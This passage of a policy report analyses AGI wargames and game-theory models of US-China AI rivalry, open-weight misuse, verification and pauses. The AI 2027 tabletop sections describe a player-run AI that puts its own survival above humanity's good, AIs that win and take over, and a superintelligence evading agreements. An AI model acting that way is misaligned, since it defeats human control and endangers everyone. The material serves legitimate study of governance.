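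A round here is best understood as the time one country needs to notice cheating and respond. Faster detection shortens the round, which lowers the chance that AGI arrives before it ends. An inspection system that exposed cheating within a month might protect a deal that would fail if exposure took a year. Abraham and colleagues put so much weight on verification for this reason, and because a country can punish only the cheating it can detect.

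Two Moonshots leaves almost no time for any of this. China aims to reach AGI within 12 months, and by the second turn an American company claims to have reached it already. Players who believed these claims had good reason to doubt that the threat of later retaliation would make Beijing keep an agreement. An entente in those conditions would need a way to check compliance almost from its first day.

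More time does not always help, however. Countries also earn money from ordinary AI while they wait, and the longer the wait, the more these earnings matter. In the model, when AGI is far off, cooperation is stable only if both countries earn more in the meantime by holding back together than by accelerating together. It isn't obvious why they would, since faster development normally gives companies better products sooner. Restraint might be more profitable if racing led to duplicated work or to accidents that frightened customers, but if racing is more profitable, a long wait makes the deal harder to keep.

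Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions matter to supporters of an entente. The model applies the full penalty for danger as soon as one country accelerates, so a second racer adds nothing to it. Most people who worry about AI would presumably disagree, since two hurried programmes create two chances of disaster. If the second racer raised the penalty of 20 in the example by 15, a country facing a racing rival would get 35 by joining the race and 38 by holding back. It would then do better to hold back even without a deal.

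The study also notes that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, China would lose less by coming second and have less reason to cheat.

In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection that RAND helped commission, Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger lies in the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments may miscalculate. On this view, accelerating could make relations more stable. In the repeated game, a higher chance of AGI in each round makes cheating more tempting, which suggests the opposite, but the game leaves out the miscalculation that worries Kreps. A shorter race would give governments fewer occasions to misread each other, but also less time to recover if they did.

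### Sabotage and the exercise CNAS wants

Some Two Moonshots players favoured acting against China's programme, an option distinct from holding back or speeding up. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models a contest between the United States and China in which each can sabotage the other. Both economies would grow most if the two countries cooperated. But in the basic version, played once, sabotage is the better choice for each country whatever the other does, so they sabotage each other.

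Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated play could support restraint under some conditions. The results evidently depend a good deal on which moves and payoffs the modeller gives the two countries, and neither study settles what real governments would do.

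Both find that shared danger makes cooperation possible. In Root's model, the conditions for cooperation can appear once the countries face growing risks from misuse, misalignment or the spread of the technology, and that cooperation would support nonproliferation. Nonproliferation might be easier to agree on than a mutual pause, because rivals can work together to keep a dangerous technology from everybody else while still competing with each other, as Washington and Moscow did with nuclear weapons.

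CNAS proposes an exercise in which officials would rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI programme. It divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. Acting in the first phase would risk a conflict over a programme that might fail on its own. Waiting until China was about to succeed would leave little time to act. CNAS adds that the phases may blur together if AGI arrives gradually or unobserved, so officials might not know which decision they were facing. It recommends that the government build a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems.

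CNAS's list of recommendations includes both diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI and preparations to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. CNAS considers these compatible. It expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in tension, and wants policymakers to manage that tension instead of choosing unmanaged competition or unrealistic cooperation.

Preparing to copy a Chinese AGI could make a deal easier, because a country that expects to catch up quickly has less to fear from coming second and so less reason to race or to attack a rival's programme. But if China worried about theft, it would guard its laboratories more closely and be less willing to admit the inspectors an agreement might require.

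American officials playing the CNAS exercise alone could show when they would favour intervention and what evidence they would demand first. The game would need a Chinese team to explore whether the threat of intervention would lead China to negotiate or retaliate.

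## Cooperation with allies and wider groups of states

International arrangements that go beyond an agreement between the United States and China need the consent of many more governments, most of them allies that build few or none of the leading AI models. Exercises in Europe and Canada covered what such countries could do, and one American series covered whether anyone could stop a dangerous capability from spreading.

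### How an open-weight model ended the cabinet's leverage

In the European exercises, senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played the cabinet of a country that had publicly backed and funded the company that developed FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model. Criminals were using the model to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Shamir and colleagues report that acting against the company, a national champion and strategic asset, meant admitting a failure of governance and accepting political and economic damage.

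The cabinet still had some leverage in the first turn. A company that runs a model on its own computers can close accounts or withdraw a dangerous feature within hours, and a company that depends partly on public money has reason to do so when ministers ask. The exercises also suggested using public funding and procurement to get more information from the developer. The cabinet badly needed that information because it had no trustworthy way to assess FlowGPT's risks independently and relied on the company's own assessments, which were voluntary and possibly biased.

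In the second turn, the cabinet learned of a competitor that was as capable as FlowGPT, had few safety constraints and was open-weight. Its developer had published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, so anyone with suitable computers could download and run it. The criminals could therefore switch to the competitor and run it on their own machines, where no company could see their requests or cut them off.

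Winning over the competitor's developer would not have solved the problem either, because even a fully cooperative developer could only have promised to be more careful with its next model. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* explains that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, and that users can remove the safety guardrails with minimal effort. Thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate.

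The cabinet needed other governments more than before, because copies could now run in any country, but those governments could do less to help. They could press websites to take down copies, ask cloud companies to watch for criminal customers and share news of attacks. These steps might reduce the damage, but it was too late to prevent the release. An agreement about open-weight models has to be in force before the dangerous model comes out, when the danger is still hypothetical and the developer can argue that its model is harmless. It would also need to include China, since CFG says Chinese models dominate the open-weight field.

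Restricting FlowGPT itself also became less worthwhile. The government would suffer the same political damage for acting against its national champion, but the criminals would lose much less. Some of FlowGPT's lawful customers might even move to the less safe competitor.

### Negotiating while the attacks continue

Players thought they needed international cooperation because the models and their risks crossed borders, but they found negotiations too slow during the crisis. They wanted multilateral frameworks that governments could activate quickly. The game included no foreign government, so the finding depends on the scenario and the officials' judgment. That judgment deserves some weight, because senior officials from three European Union countries know well how long many governments take to agree.

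Some of the delay began inside the cabinet. Players had no clear triggers for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing. In a multilateral negotiation, every government would have to settle that question, and those that criminals had not yet attacked would have the least reason to hurry. If ten governments each had an independent 80 percent chance of reaching a position within a week, the chance that all ten would be ready by then would be about 11 percent, compared with 64 percent for two governments.

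The lack of independent evaluation would slow cooperation further. A cabinet that cannot test a model itself can only tell its allies what the developer has told it, and they may doubt an assessment from a company that the cabinet funds.

Governments can do most of their bargaining before a crisis if they agree on a framework they can activate quickly. It would set out what counts as an emergency, who has to be told and what each government will then do. Governments may accept such rules more easily while nobody knows whose company will cause the emergency. But ministers don't often spend much effort on a crisis that hasn't happened. Players saw the crisis as an opportunity because it brought attention, resources and political will that governments could use for lasting preparations. These preparations would help with the next emergency but do little for the current one.

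Players also disagreed over whether to keep threat intelligence about the attacks within "minilateral" networks (small groups of countries that trust each other) or share it broadly, even with potential adversaries.

There are reasonable arguments both for sharing threat intelligence with unfriendly countries and for withholding it. The intelligence can include the flaw that attackers are exploiting, which a hostile government could use against any country that had not yet repaired it. That government might also work out how the information was obtained and close off the source. But criminals can hijack computers in an unfriendly country and use them to attack everyone else, so withholding intelligence from that country can also put others at risk. Secrecy about how criminals misuse FlowGPT is also less useful once they can do the same things with a model that anybody can download.

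Who should be told could depend on the information. Governments could send everyone a general warning at once and, until a repair is ready, give the details of a flaw only to the people who have to repair it. Software companies already handle many vulnerabilities in roughly this way. The approach would not settle every case, because rivals also run some of the flawed systems and would have to repair their own.

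Rival blocs already share some information that is not secret. The organisers based the exercises on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated experts to the report's advisory panel. The panel provides only technical feedback and endorses no particular policy, which probably makes it easier for governments that disagree about policy to take part. A report like this can give governments a common account of the risks before a crisis, but they cannot use it to identify who is attacking their hospitals during one.

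### Limiting the spread of a capability or preparing for it

RAND's Viral Uplift exercises dealt more directly with the spread of dangerous capabilities. In the scenario, several states and non-state groups were racing to acquire the same AI-enabled capability. Players had to consider whether it would work better to restrict AI models or to focus on the particular actors who might misuse them.

Restricting models requires much wider international agreement than watching or disrupting a particular group. Restrictions work only if almost every country with a capable developer adopts them, because a group that cannot get a model from one country can get it from another. To watch or disrupt a particular group, the United States needs only the partners who can help with that group.

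According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary of the exercises, containing advanced AI capabilities is likely infeasible, and players consistently put resilience first. Shenk and colleagues are more cautious in their key takeaways. They write that players' advice depended on judgments including whether to restrict models or pursue threat actors, and that the capability players most wanted was early-warning systems.

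Resilience appeals to a government that doubts it can get a deal, because the government can start alone and its preparations remain useful if other countries refuse to cooperate or later cheat. An agreed limit may prevent far more harm while it holds, but it offers little protection once somebody breaks it. In Root's more hopeful model, shared fear of misuse can lead rivals to cooperate on nonproliferation. The Viral Uplift players had plenty of reason to fear misuse, but they still gave priority to resilience, which the United States could build for itself.

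The format may have encouraged that preference. RAND asked Americans how their own government should prepare, and a plan that depends on 20 foreign parliaments doesn't suit that question. Players still wanted to monitor and analyze the technology's proliferation, which a government would need to do whether it hoped to enforce an agreement or only to know whom to guard against. They also raised the tension between security and scientific and commercial progress. Any agreed limit would have to address this tension, since work may move elsewhere when a country restricts its own researchers.

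At the 2025 Munich Security Conference, NTI (2025), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, presented a related scenario of AI misuse to senior international leaders from government, industry, universities and think tanks. The leaders concluded that pragmatic solutions exist. This sounds more optimistic, but it concerns solutions in general and does not contradict the view that containment would probably fail.

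### What Canadian participants wanted from other countries

Canada has to think about AGI as a country that will probably not build it. On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office and CIGI held a workshop in Ottawa where about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives discussed five scenarios for 2030. These ranged from AI having stopped improving to a rogue superintelligence, meaning an uncontrollable system far more capable than people. Participants had no single crisis to resolve, so they spent the day discussing risks and policies.

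CIGI concluded that managing the risks would probably require significant international cooperation, including between rival AI powers. It recommended that all governments, especially those of the United States and China, begin to develop the building blocks for that cooperation. It added that if the leading powers were unwilling, other countries should lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later.

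A country without a leading AI company can help prepare an agreement early, which would save time in an emergency. Canadian officials, for example, can draft rules, fund research on verification and find out which terms other middle powers would accept. The Network for Strategic Analysis's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider* cites the exercise in Canada's security debate and acknowledges the obvious objection that Canada will not build AGI. However, the two governments whose consent matters most would not have helped write the agreement, and either might reject it for that reason alone.

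In the scenario where AI had stalled, participants asked for information sharing among allies and common ways to evaluate AI systems. When AI was close to AGI, they wanted cooperation and verification across jurisdictions, and worried about middle powers caught between competing blocs. When the United States and China each had a superintelligence, they wanted the two countries to have diplomatic channels and protocols for sharing information. They generally considered export controls necessary there, but thought governments had to position them carefully to avoid worsening tensions.

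Participants viewed an American artificial superintelligence (ASI) very differently from a Chinese one. Some called China's sole possession of ASI "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and nobody in that discussion identified a benefit. They suggested that countries with difficult relations with China could jointly press it for safe terms of use. Several assumed that shared values would reduce the danger if the United States developed ASI first. When someone asked what would happen if American politics changed the alliance, some participants thought the pragmatic course was "to hope to be on their good side when they develop ASI".

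The group that discussed sole American control was less comfortable. Its members feared that an adversary might launch a nuclear strike before the gap in power grew too large. They also considered that the leading country might sign an agreement, pretend to destroy its system and continue in secret. Verification would therefore have to cover an ally as well, and Canada might find it awkward to demand inspections of the country that defends it.

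Participants supported a binding agreement most strongly in the rogue superintelligence discussion, because they thought everyone would be motivated to avoid the risk of humanity's destruction. Players in Robot Insurgency likewise wanted to work with China once they knew they faced a rogue AI. The Canadians emphasized acting beforehand more, since they expected events to move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions". Several proposed using less capable AI agents to monitor compliance and to deliver a machine-readable agreement that would not depend on cooperation between hostile countries. Those countries would still have to let the agents in and believe that nobody had tampered with them.

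In the closing session, participants called for open international monitoring of AI capabilities, with concrete measures and responses tied to particular thresholds. These closely resemble the thresholds that officials wanted in Europe. One Canadian participant was pessimistic about going further, saying "Mutual disarmament will not happen."

The workshop's preference for international cooperation is unsurprising. One of its co-hosts was an initiative that CIGI created to advance the international governance of AI. The published scenarios, which the organisers adapted from a paper they had shared with participants beforehand, present international cooperation as the response to each of the three kinds of superintelligence. CIGI notes that the final text does not necessarily reflect every participant's views. The remarks about American goodwill and disarmament are more informative, because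 they conflict with the organisers' recommendations.

### The White House exercise of 2022

The American government examined the rivalry with China more secretly. Jake Sullivan told TIME that the officials in the 2022 exercise met in the White House Situation Room. They came from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

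The officials tried to anticipate what the United States and China would do, and Sullivan described "playing them against each other to see how the race might unfold". The results are classified, and Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended, so outsiders cannot say whether the two sides reached a deal in any scenario, or whether the rules allowed one. All the participants Sullivan named came from American agencies, so if the officials considered what allies would do, they apparently had to work it out themselves.

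In an interview for The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, published in January 2026, Sullivan said the scenarios assumed that American export controls on advanced chips would continue. President Trump had since allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, and Sullivan said that leaving out this possibility was perhaps "a failure of imagination on my part".

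The mistake was about future US policy, which the officials in the room might have expected to know best. Allied governments are even less able to predict that policy, and some have to decide whether to give up their own sales based on what they expect it to be.

### What allies give each other and what they withhold

A deal with a rival over AGI would mostly exchange one side's restraint for the other's, while allies more often exchange information, access to technology and matching policies. British officials, for example, can offer experience in testing models. After the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Anthropic's Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute's work. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that Britain planned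 to work with France, Germany and Canada, and to publish best practice on evaluating models.

That is close to what the cabinet in the FlowGPT scenario lacked. The AI Security Institute, which helped run the European exercises, does this kind of testing itself, so it stands to benefit from the call for independent technical capacity. But governments do need this capacity, because it lets them evaluate a model without relying on the developer's claims and give their partners useful information.

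Access to Mythos itself was less equal. CEPA's *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion* describes a circle in which companies can cite the risk of EU regulation to justify restricting access, while Washington can cite national security to justify keeping it restricted. CEPA says Britain was in a different position because it had designed its institute to carry out tests as well as coordinate regulation. The small networks of trusted countries that some players favoured may therefore exclude close allies as well as adversaries.

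Governments that make a deal with a rival worry that it will cheat and use the time to get ahead, while a weaker ally worries more that the stronger one will change its mind or keep the best technology for itself. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* argues that European cyber defenders need viable alternatives because the US government can restrict access to critical technologies on its own. It considers full technological independence neither achievable nor practical, so some dependence will remain. Inspectors would do little to ease the weaker ally's worry, because the stronger one can withdraw access openly.

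Allies can pass on a warning faster than rivals because their officials already work together and have secure ways to talk, while a back channel to Beijing has to be built first. This advantage shrinks when allies need to make a joint decision, since each additional government has its own ministers, companies and laws to consider. Two rivals with a working line might get a warning through before a large alliance had agreed on a statement.

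Allies also bargain with each other from unequal positions. CERRE's *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) recounts how Washington pressed the Netherlands to stop exporting advanced chipmaking machines to China, despite opposition from ASML, the Dutch company that makes them. CERRE also found that coordination with Europe on AI and national security was limited even under President Biden. These machines are among the few things that would give a European government bargaining power in such talks. RAND Europe's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has only limited leverage over the advanced AI supply chain, and that some of its governments are more aware of the newest developments than others. In the FlowGPT sessions nobody played Washington, so the cabinets never had to find out what the Americans would want in return for help.

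## Negotiation between teams in the Intelligence Rising game

In Intelligence Rising, a team offered a deal can refuse it, bargain over it, or accept it and then cheat. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) report in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* that teams usually raced and that cooperation was very difficult, but that good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

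### How a round works

A standard game has four teams: the American and Chinese governments and one technology company from each country, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most teams have two or three players. The designers tried other kinds of team in early games, but teams that neither did advanced AI research nor directly governed it had few useful moves and rarely affected the outcome.

According to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a set of slides that introduces players to the rules, a game has four to six rounds, each representing two years and taking about 30 minutes to play. The teams negotiate, then commit to their moves without knowing what the others have chosen. Each team assigns its AI researchers to projects and has two policy actions, which can be almost anything the players think of, from drafting a law to blockading Taiwan. A government that uses one policy action to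 set up a joint safety body has only one left for its other goals.

Research follows a "technology tree", which shows the advances a team must make before attempting others. The top level is radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. It can be an AGI that pursues goals or a broad set of AI services that together can do as much. Lower levels bring useful products but also "concerns", such as mass unemployment or disinformation, which players can try to reduce. Unaddressed concerns lower global stability. In one example from the study, stability starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth round.

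The facilitator settles many actions by rolling several six-sided dice. Each die has a one-in-three chance of success, which requires a five or six. A roll usually also decides whether a transformative system is safe. If two teams deploy such systems, each rolls separately, and one unsafe system is enough for the game to end badly. If each system had a 70 percent chance of being safe, both would be safe only 49 percent of the time. Rivals who built one system together would presumably need only one roll, which gives them a reason to consider joint development.

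A team can win by building transformative AI safely, or by keeping its military, cyber or "soft" power, or its budget, three points above the next highest team's for a full round. Everybody loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone builds transformative AI without enough safety work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is another's loss. That is true of the contest for power, but rivals can still bargain over how to avoid the outcomes in which everybody loses.

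Teams can hide their research assignments and one of their two policy actions, which the facilitator then resolves privately. An agreement to slow research therefore restricts something teams can easily do in secret. After teams sign one, the facilitator can use an optional "defection check", asking each party in private whether it will comply or try to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties have put a lot of effort into verification. In the study's example, a treaty led by the United States and China, at least one party with a lot of research capacity usually cheats.

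### How the facilitators drew their conclusions

Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran the 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, for a total of almost 200 hours of play. All three had helped design the game. The organisers encouraged them to fill in a form after each session, recounting the main events and ranking the presence of 11 themes, including agreements between states or companies. They completed it for 17 games.

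Alexander Saeri, the study's fourth author, had not run any of the games. He gave each facilitator a summary of their own forms, and the facilitators separately listed their answers to three questions about what they had learned. Saeri then led a session in which they grouped and discussed the answers.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how many games produced an agreement, how many agreements held, or the rankings from the forms. They refer to games with an agreement to slow down or jointly develop transformative AI only as "the few games". They list the emergence of international agreements among the game's recurring themes, so less ambitious agreements were presumably more common.

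The facilitators acknowledge that they resolved some actions differently, including a government's takeover of a company and the safety of an advanced system. They also regularly exchanged lessons, so their three recollections are not independent evidence. A facilitator who expects treaties to fail may remember the failures better, and may also have decided how hard it was to cheat in the game.

At least 39 of the games included players with expert knowledge of AI or its governance. The groups came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses, and five games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI risk is common. The list of clients has no category for governments. The games are therefore weaker evidence than RAND's of what experienced officials would want.

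### What teams agreed to and what broke the agreements

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' examples suggest a typical order of events, though they don't follow any single game from start to finish. In the first rounds, government teams tend to worry about familiar problems such as privacy and disinformation, while companies spend a lot of time telling both governments that AI safety matters. In almost every game, at least one team starts to champion AI safety, sometimes only midway through and possibly just to gain soft power. Teams can cooperate on safety research without giving up much at this stage, because nobody is close to winning.

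Teams seem to reach agreements more easily when they begin cooperating early and keep expanding that cooperation, or when the players are inclined to cooperate anyway. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) reported this in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, drawing on more than 30 earlier sessions, most of them with looser rules. A common threat also helped, such as a dangerous technology nearing completion or a major accident, and players then sometimes forgave espionage and sabotage. The effect of a common threat fits what RAND's players said about working with China against a rogue AI, although in these games the other side was present and could agree. Avin and colleagues called their results preliminary and had played only a small number of games under the more structured rules.

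An early agreement can also weaken without anyone breaking it. In some games, governments took strong action on safety in the first rounds and then moved on to other goals. Each government has two policy actions every two years, so maintaining an old agreement means neglecting something else.

By the middle of the game, teams have often set up joint organisations, such as a safety collaboration among American companies or a partnership between a company and its government. Most of these deals are between teams from the same country. Partners can share the cost of safety research, but they can also use the deals to compete against the other country. In most games the two states race through their companies, by funding them or buying their services, but in a large minority they compete directly. Hostile moves can also come early, such as the American ban on chip exports in the Paris session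 that TIME described.

The most ambitious negotiations tend to come at the end of the game. When players portray American and Chinese leaders more realistically, a race often ends in talks between the two countries, but under time pressure the two sides usually fail to find terms that satisfy both. Sometimes they hastily draft an agreement, but one side often then breaks it, and the game ends in cyberattacks or military conflict within minutes.

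A late treaty leaves the parties no time to build a verification system, so cheating is easy. The players also know the session is about to end, which weakens the threat of retaliation, as in the last round of the repeated game described earlier. Some of the cheating may therefore result from the session's time limit. But a real government about to deploy transformative AI might also expect that nobody could punish it afterwards.

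Theft also makes late bargaining harder. Teams very often stole AI models or research secrets, and the victims frequently found out only near the end. Surprisingly often, one bloc led in AI research while the other led in cyber power, so a successful theft in the last round could erase the research lead at once. The theft would also change what each side could expect without a deal, so a team that had wanted a treaty because it was losing might no longer see a need for one.

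The facilitators noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up ordinary military force. They suggest this may be because armies grow in public, while teams can build up cyber power in secret. A rival can respond to a visible deployment or offer to match cuts to it, but can't easily bargain over a capability it hasn't seen.

Military attacks on the leading team never improved the ending, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. War destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to deploy their AI before anyone could stop them.

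American elections also caused trouble. They happen every second round, and the facilitator decides them with a dice roll that takes account of events in the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually damaged agreements, because other states could no longer rely on them. This depended heavily on how the players portrayed the new president, and they note that even American citizens were not good at switching quickly between playing a Democratic and a Republican president. The games are therefore weak evidence about what either party would do. But an agreement that takes years to build has to survive several elections, whichever party wins.

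Some players decided to pause before reaching transformative AI, which frequently led to better endings because it left time to check that the technology was safe. The facilitators call such caution "perhaps less realistic". Once a system was ready, no team in the games they observed delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. An agreement to stop therefore seems far more promising before any team has a system to deploy.

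The facilitators thought teams had the best chance if they recognised the scale of the problem early, built trust over years and then signed treaties with rigorous verification. Even then, a game typically needed a final dice roll for safety. A treaty that everyone keeps can give researchers more time, but they may still fail to make the system safe.

### When companies and their governments want different things

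A treaty between the United States and China also depends on companies that may have their own reasons to break it. In one of the study's examples, Microsoft signs a treaty promising not to advance the most capable AI until all the safety research is complete, then secretly continues its work. The US government could comply with a treaty while an American company violated it. Chinese players who discovered the research would have to guess whether the US government had known.

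American companies acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. They generally sided with the United States or other Western governments, but often wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. In quite a few games, they agreed to develop autonomous weapons in exchange for government resources. By the later rounds, a company could match or exceed its government in research capacity and in cash to spend on AI, so officials had limited ways to pressure it.

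Companies also had an incentive to let others do the safety research, because researchers they assigned to it were not helping them win. They would put most of their researchers into making AI more capable, often while urging governments to invest in safety. As transformative AI came within reach, they hurriedly assigned researchers to the missing safety work and encouraged other teams to do the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think agreements to share safety research are worth having even if some members contribute very little, since an unsafe system threatens everyone.

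American teams sometimes responded with public-private partnerships, but the companies often kept the final decision on whether to deploy. The government then supplied military protection for a project it did not fully control.

The study concludes that nationalisation, in which a government takes over a company, was the most effective way to coordinate, especially when international agreements supported it. A state that controls its leading laboratory can at least carry out the agreements it signs. But states still deceived each other, and in the few games that combined nationalisation with an agreement, deception could still cause the agreement to collapse.

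Nationalisation was easier for China, partly because the facilitators made an American attempt pass an extra check, which could stand for opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. Those are reasonable assumptions about the United States, but they mean that China's advantage in the game is not independent evidence of a real one. It also helped that the players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often sat at the same table and planned their moves together, though nobody had told them to.

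Most of the players were young, educated and relatively affluent people in Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese roles than Western ones. The facilitators observed that these players generally made China at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and more consistent. This shows how Western players imagine the Chinese government, which might in reality be more willing to race or less able to control its companies.

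Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the game focused on large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, while startups were producing many of the most innovative systems. Outside startups could appear as sudden events but were not parties to the main negotiations. A real agreement would have to bind them as well, and a company that joined the race after the signing would not be a party to it.

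### A promise not to dominate the loser

Running the games led the facilitators to think that a deal needed to include a promise by both sides to respect each other's autonomy after one of them had built transformative AI. Without that promise, a government that was falling behind could see its rival's success as a threat to its existence and feel justified in attacking. This could happen even if the leading side had done excellent safety work, because a system that safely did what the US government wanted might still frighten the Chinese government.

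Unlike a pause, an autonomy agreement lets the leader in the race continue, provided it promises that both democratic and non-democratic governments will survive. The facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, said they had become more accepting of China winning the race, especially with such an agreement. They thought that outcome far better than a global catastrophe.

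Such a deal is difficult because the winner has to keep its promise after becoming powerful enough to break it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask what would stop China from breaking an agreement to let Western countries develop their own transformative AI, perhaps with some restrictions, if China developed it first. They suggest building technical safeguards into the AI, with outside oversight to confirm that developers had done so. Each government would then have to let its rival examine its most sensitive national security project, which they call an unprecedented level of cooperation.

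The parties would also have to decide what autonomy means. If China refused to let the West build its own system, Western countries might have to rely on a Chinese one that censored information or watched their citizens. China would face the same problem if the United States won. Existing disputes also make a deal harder. Beijing does not accept that Taiwan is a separate state, so a promise to respect every government's independence might require it to give up a decades-old aim. Few teams would agree to that in the last 30 minutes of a game, and few governments probably would in a real crisis.

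### How the game has changed

The study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues leaves out games played with the newest version of the rules, to which the designers added a "policy tree" in 2023, based on research into ways of governing advanced AI. In the older games, players on government teams often struggled to think of effective regulations and reacted to problems only after they had appeared. A policy tree could give them better ideas sooner, and perhaps lead to earlier agreements, but the 43 games in the study can't show whether it does. The designers also created separate rules for computing power at a participant's request.

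Technology Strategy Roleplay, the charity that now runs the game, reported about 50 games overall by April 2024 and at least eight facilitators, four of them still in training (*Annual Report and Unaudited Financial Statements*, 2024). More facilitators would make it easier to tell which patterns come from the players and which from the person running the session. The charity's clients by then included government AI policy teams. It had also run two of three planned "high-stakes" games, which were meant to bring together people from industry, government and civil society in support of a documentary film. An academic partner experimented with spreading one game over three sessions. Players with days between rounds might draft more careful agreements than players with a few minutes. The charity spent about £220,000 in the year to April 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Technology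 Strategy Roleplay*.

Axios reported that by March 2025 the company teams could include OpenAI or DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, which added some of the startups the game had lacked. A full game took four to five hours and an abbreviated one about three. Gruetzemacher told Axios that the team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten the game and that "it just doesn't work".

Gruetzemacher also wanted to play the game in Washington, especially with members of the Trump administration, to help them see the need for some coordination on developing AI. Those players would know better than most students what an American president could promise and what Congress or the companies might block, but the people playing the Chinese government would probably still be Americans.

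## Mutual pauses in the AI 2027 tabletops

In the AI Futures Project's tabletop, one player plays the AI and receives a set of goals, which they can pursue while the governments negotiate a pause. In Intelligence Rising, nobody plays the AI, and a dice roll usually settles whether a transformative AI is safe.

The exercise shares its name and much of its story with the project's best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* draws partly on wargames and has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down.

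### How a session works

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, described one session in June 2025 in the newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*. Of the dozen people there, two played the US president and the chief of staff, one represented everybody who works on AI safety, and Adler played the AI. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months, during which AI improved at the pace forecast in the scenario. In that forecast, AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors, so superhuman AI arrives by the end of 2027.

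*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, moved the start to January 2028 for a later session, when a leading American company has just built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. The roles include the US government, China, the press and public, the AIs, and the company's leadership and safety team. The facilitator, known as "Reality", plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when the outcome of a contested action is uncertain. The organisers expected the session to last three to four hours, though a player from another game remembered that one taking more than six.

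In the AI 2027 tabletops, the organisers ask players to do what their characters would realistically do, given what those characters know and want. A player who thinks a real president would ignore a warning about AI is supposed to ignore it, even if everybody at the table can foresee the consequences. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, a team tries to meet a victory condition.

Dice also determine the AI's values at the start. In Adler's game the roll went badly for the humans, producing an AI that was not evil but would choose its own survival over doing what was right for humanity. The organisers use dice because they believe nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so the first powerful ones might or might not share human values. The possible values the organisers choose, and the odds they give each, strongly affect how dangerous it is to go without a pause.

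The AI becomes more capable as the rounds pass, including at training even more powerful systems, but the person playing it does not. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than a human player could, so the games may underestimate how easily an AI could get around an agreement.

The AI Futures Project offers on its *About Us* page to run the exercise for other groups or let them run it themselves. Nobody appears to have published a count of how the games ended. The closest thing is a statement that many of them end with one person taking over the world, in the description of The Win-Win Podcast's interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025). That would be terrible for China, but also for almost everybody in the winner's own country, so even Americans confident of beating China could have a reason to want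 a pause.

### Two games with opposite results

One participant played two variants of the exercise and later compared them. The first resembled the verified agreement between the United States and China that *AI 2040* proposes. In it, the US leadership was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the organisers expect the real leadership to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, and the humans won easily.

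In the second variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese leadership was worried and competent, and it considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The people playing the companies, the safety community and Europe acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to. China did not get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

The participant attributed this to China having much less leverage. The United States had more computing power and more international influence. Without a deal, the United States could win the race while China would lose it, and both would face the same risk that AI would take over. China would therefore accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. When China made a counterproposal, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

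In the second game, a worried China had no comparable leverage over Washington. Even if it led in safety and put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, it would have nothing to offer an American government and a leading company that did not care about the risk of a takeover. It also had very little time, because the scenario began about nine months before superintelligence.

Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly. He agreed its situation was rough, but wanted to try the variant again to see whether China could win by pressing harder for a deal early on. At that point the Americans would be less sure of winning, but they would also have seen less evidence that AI was dangerous, so they might feel less need for a deal.

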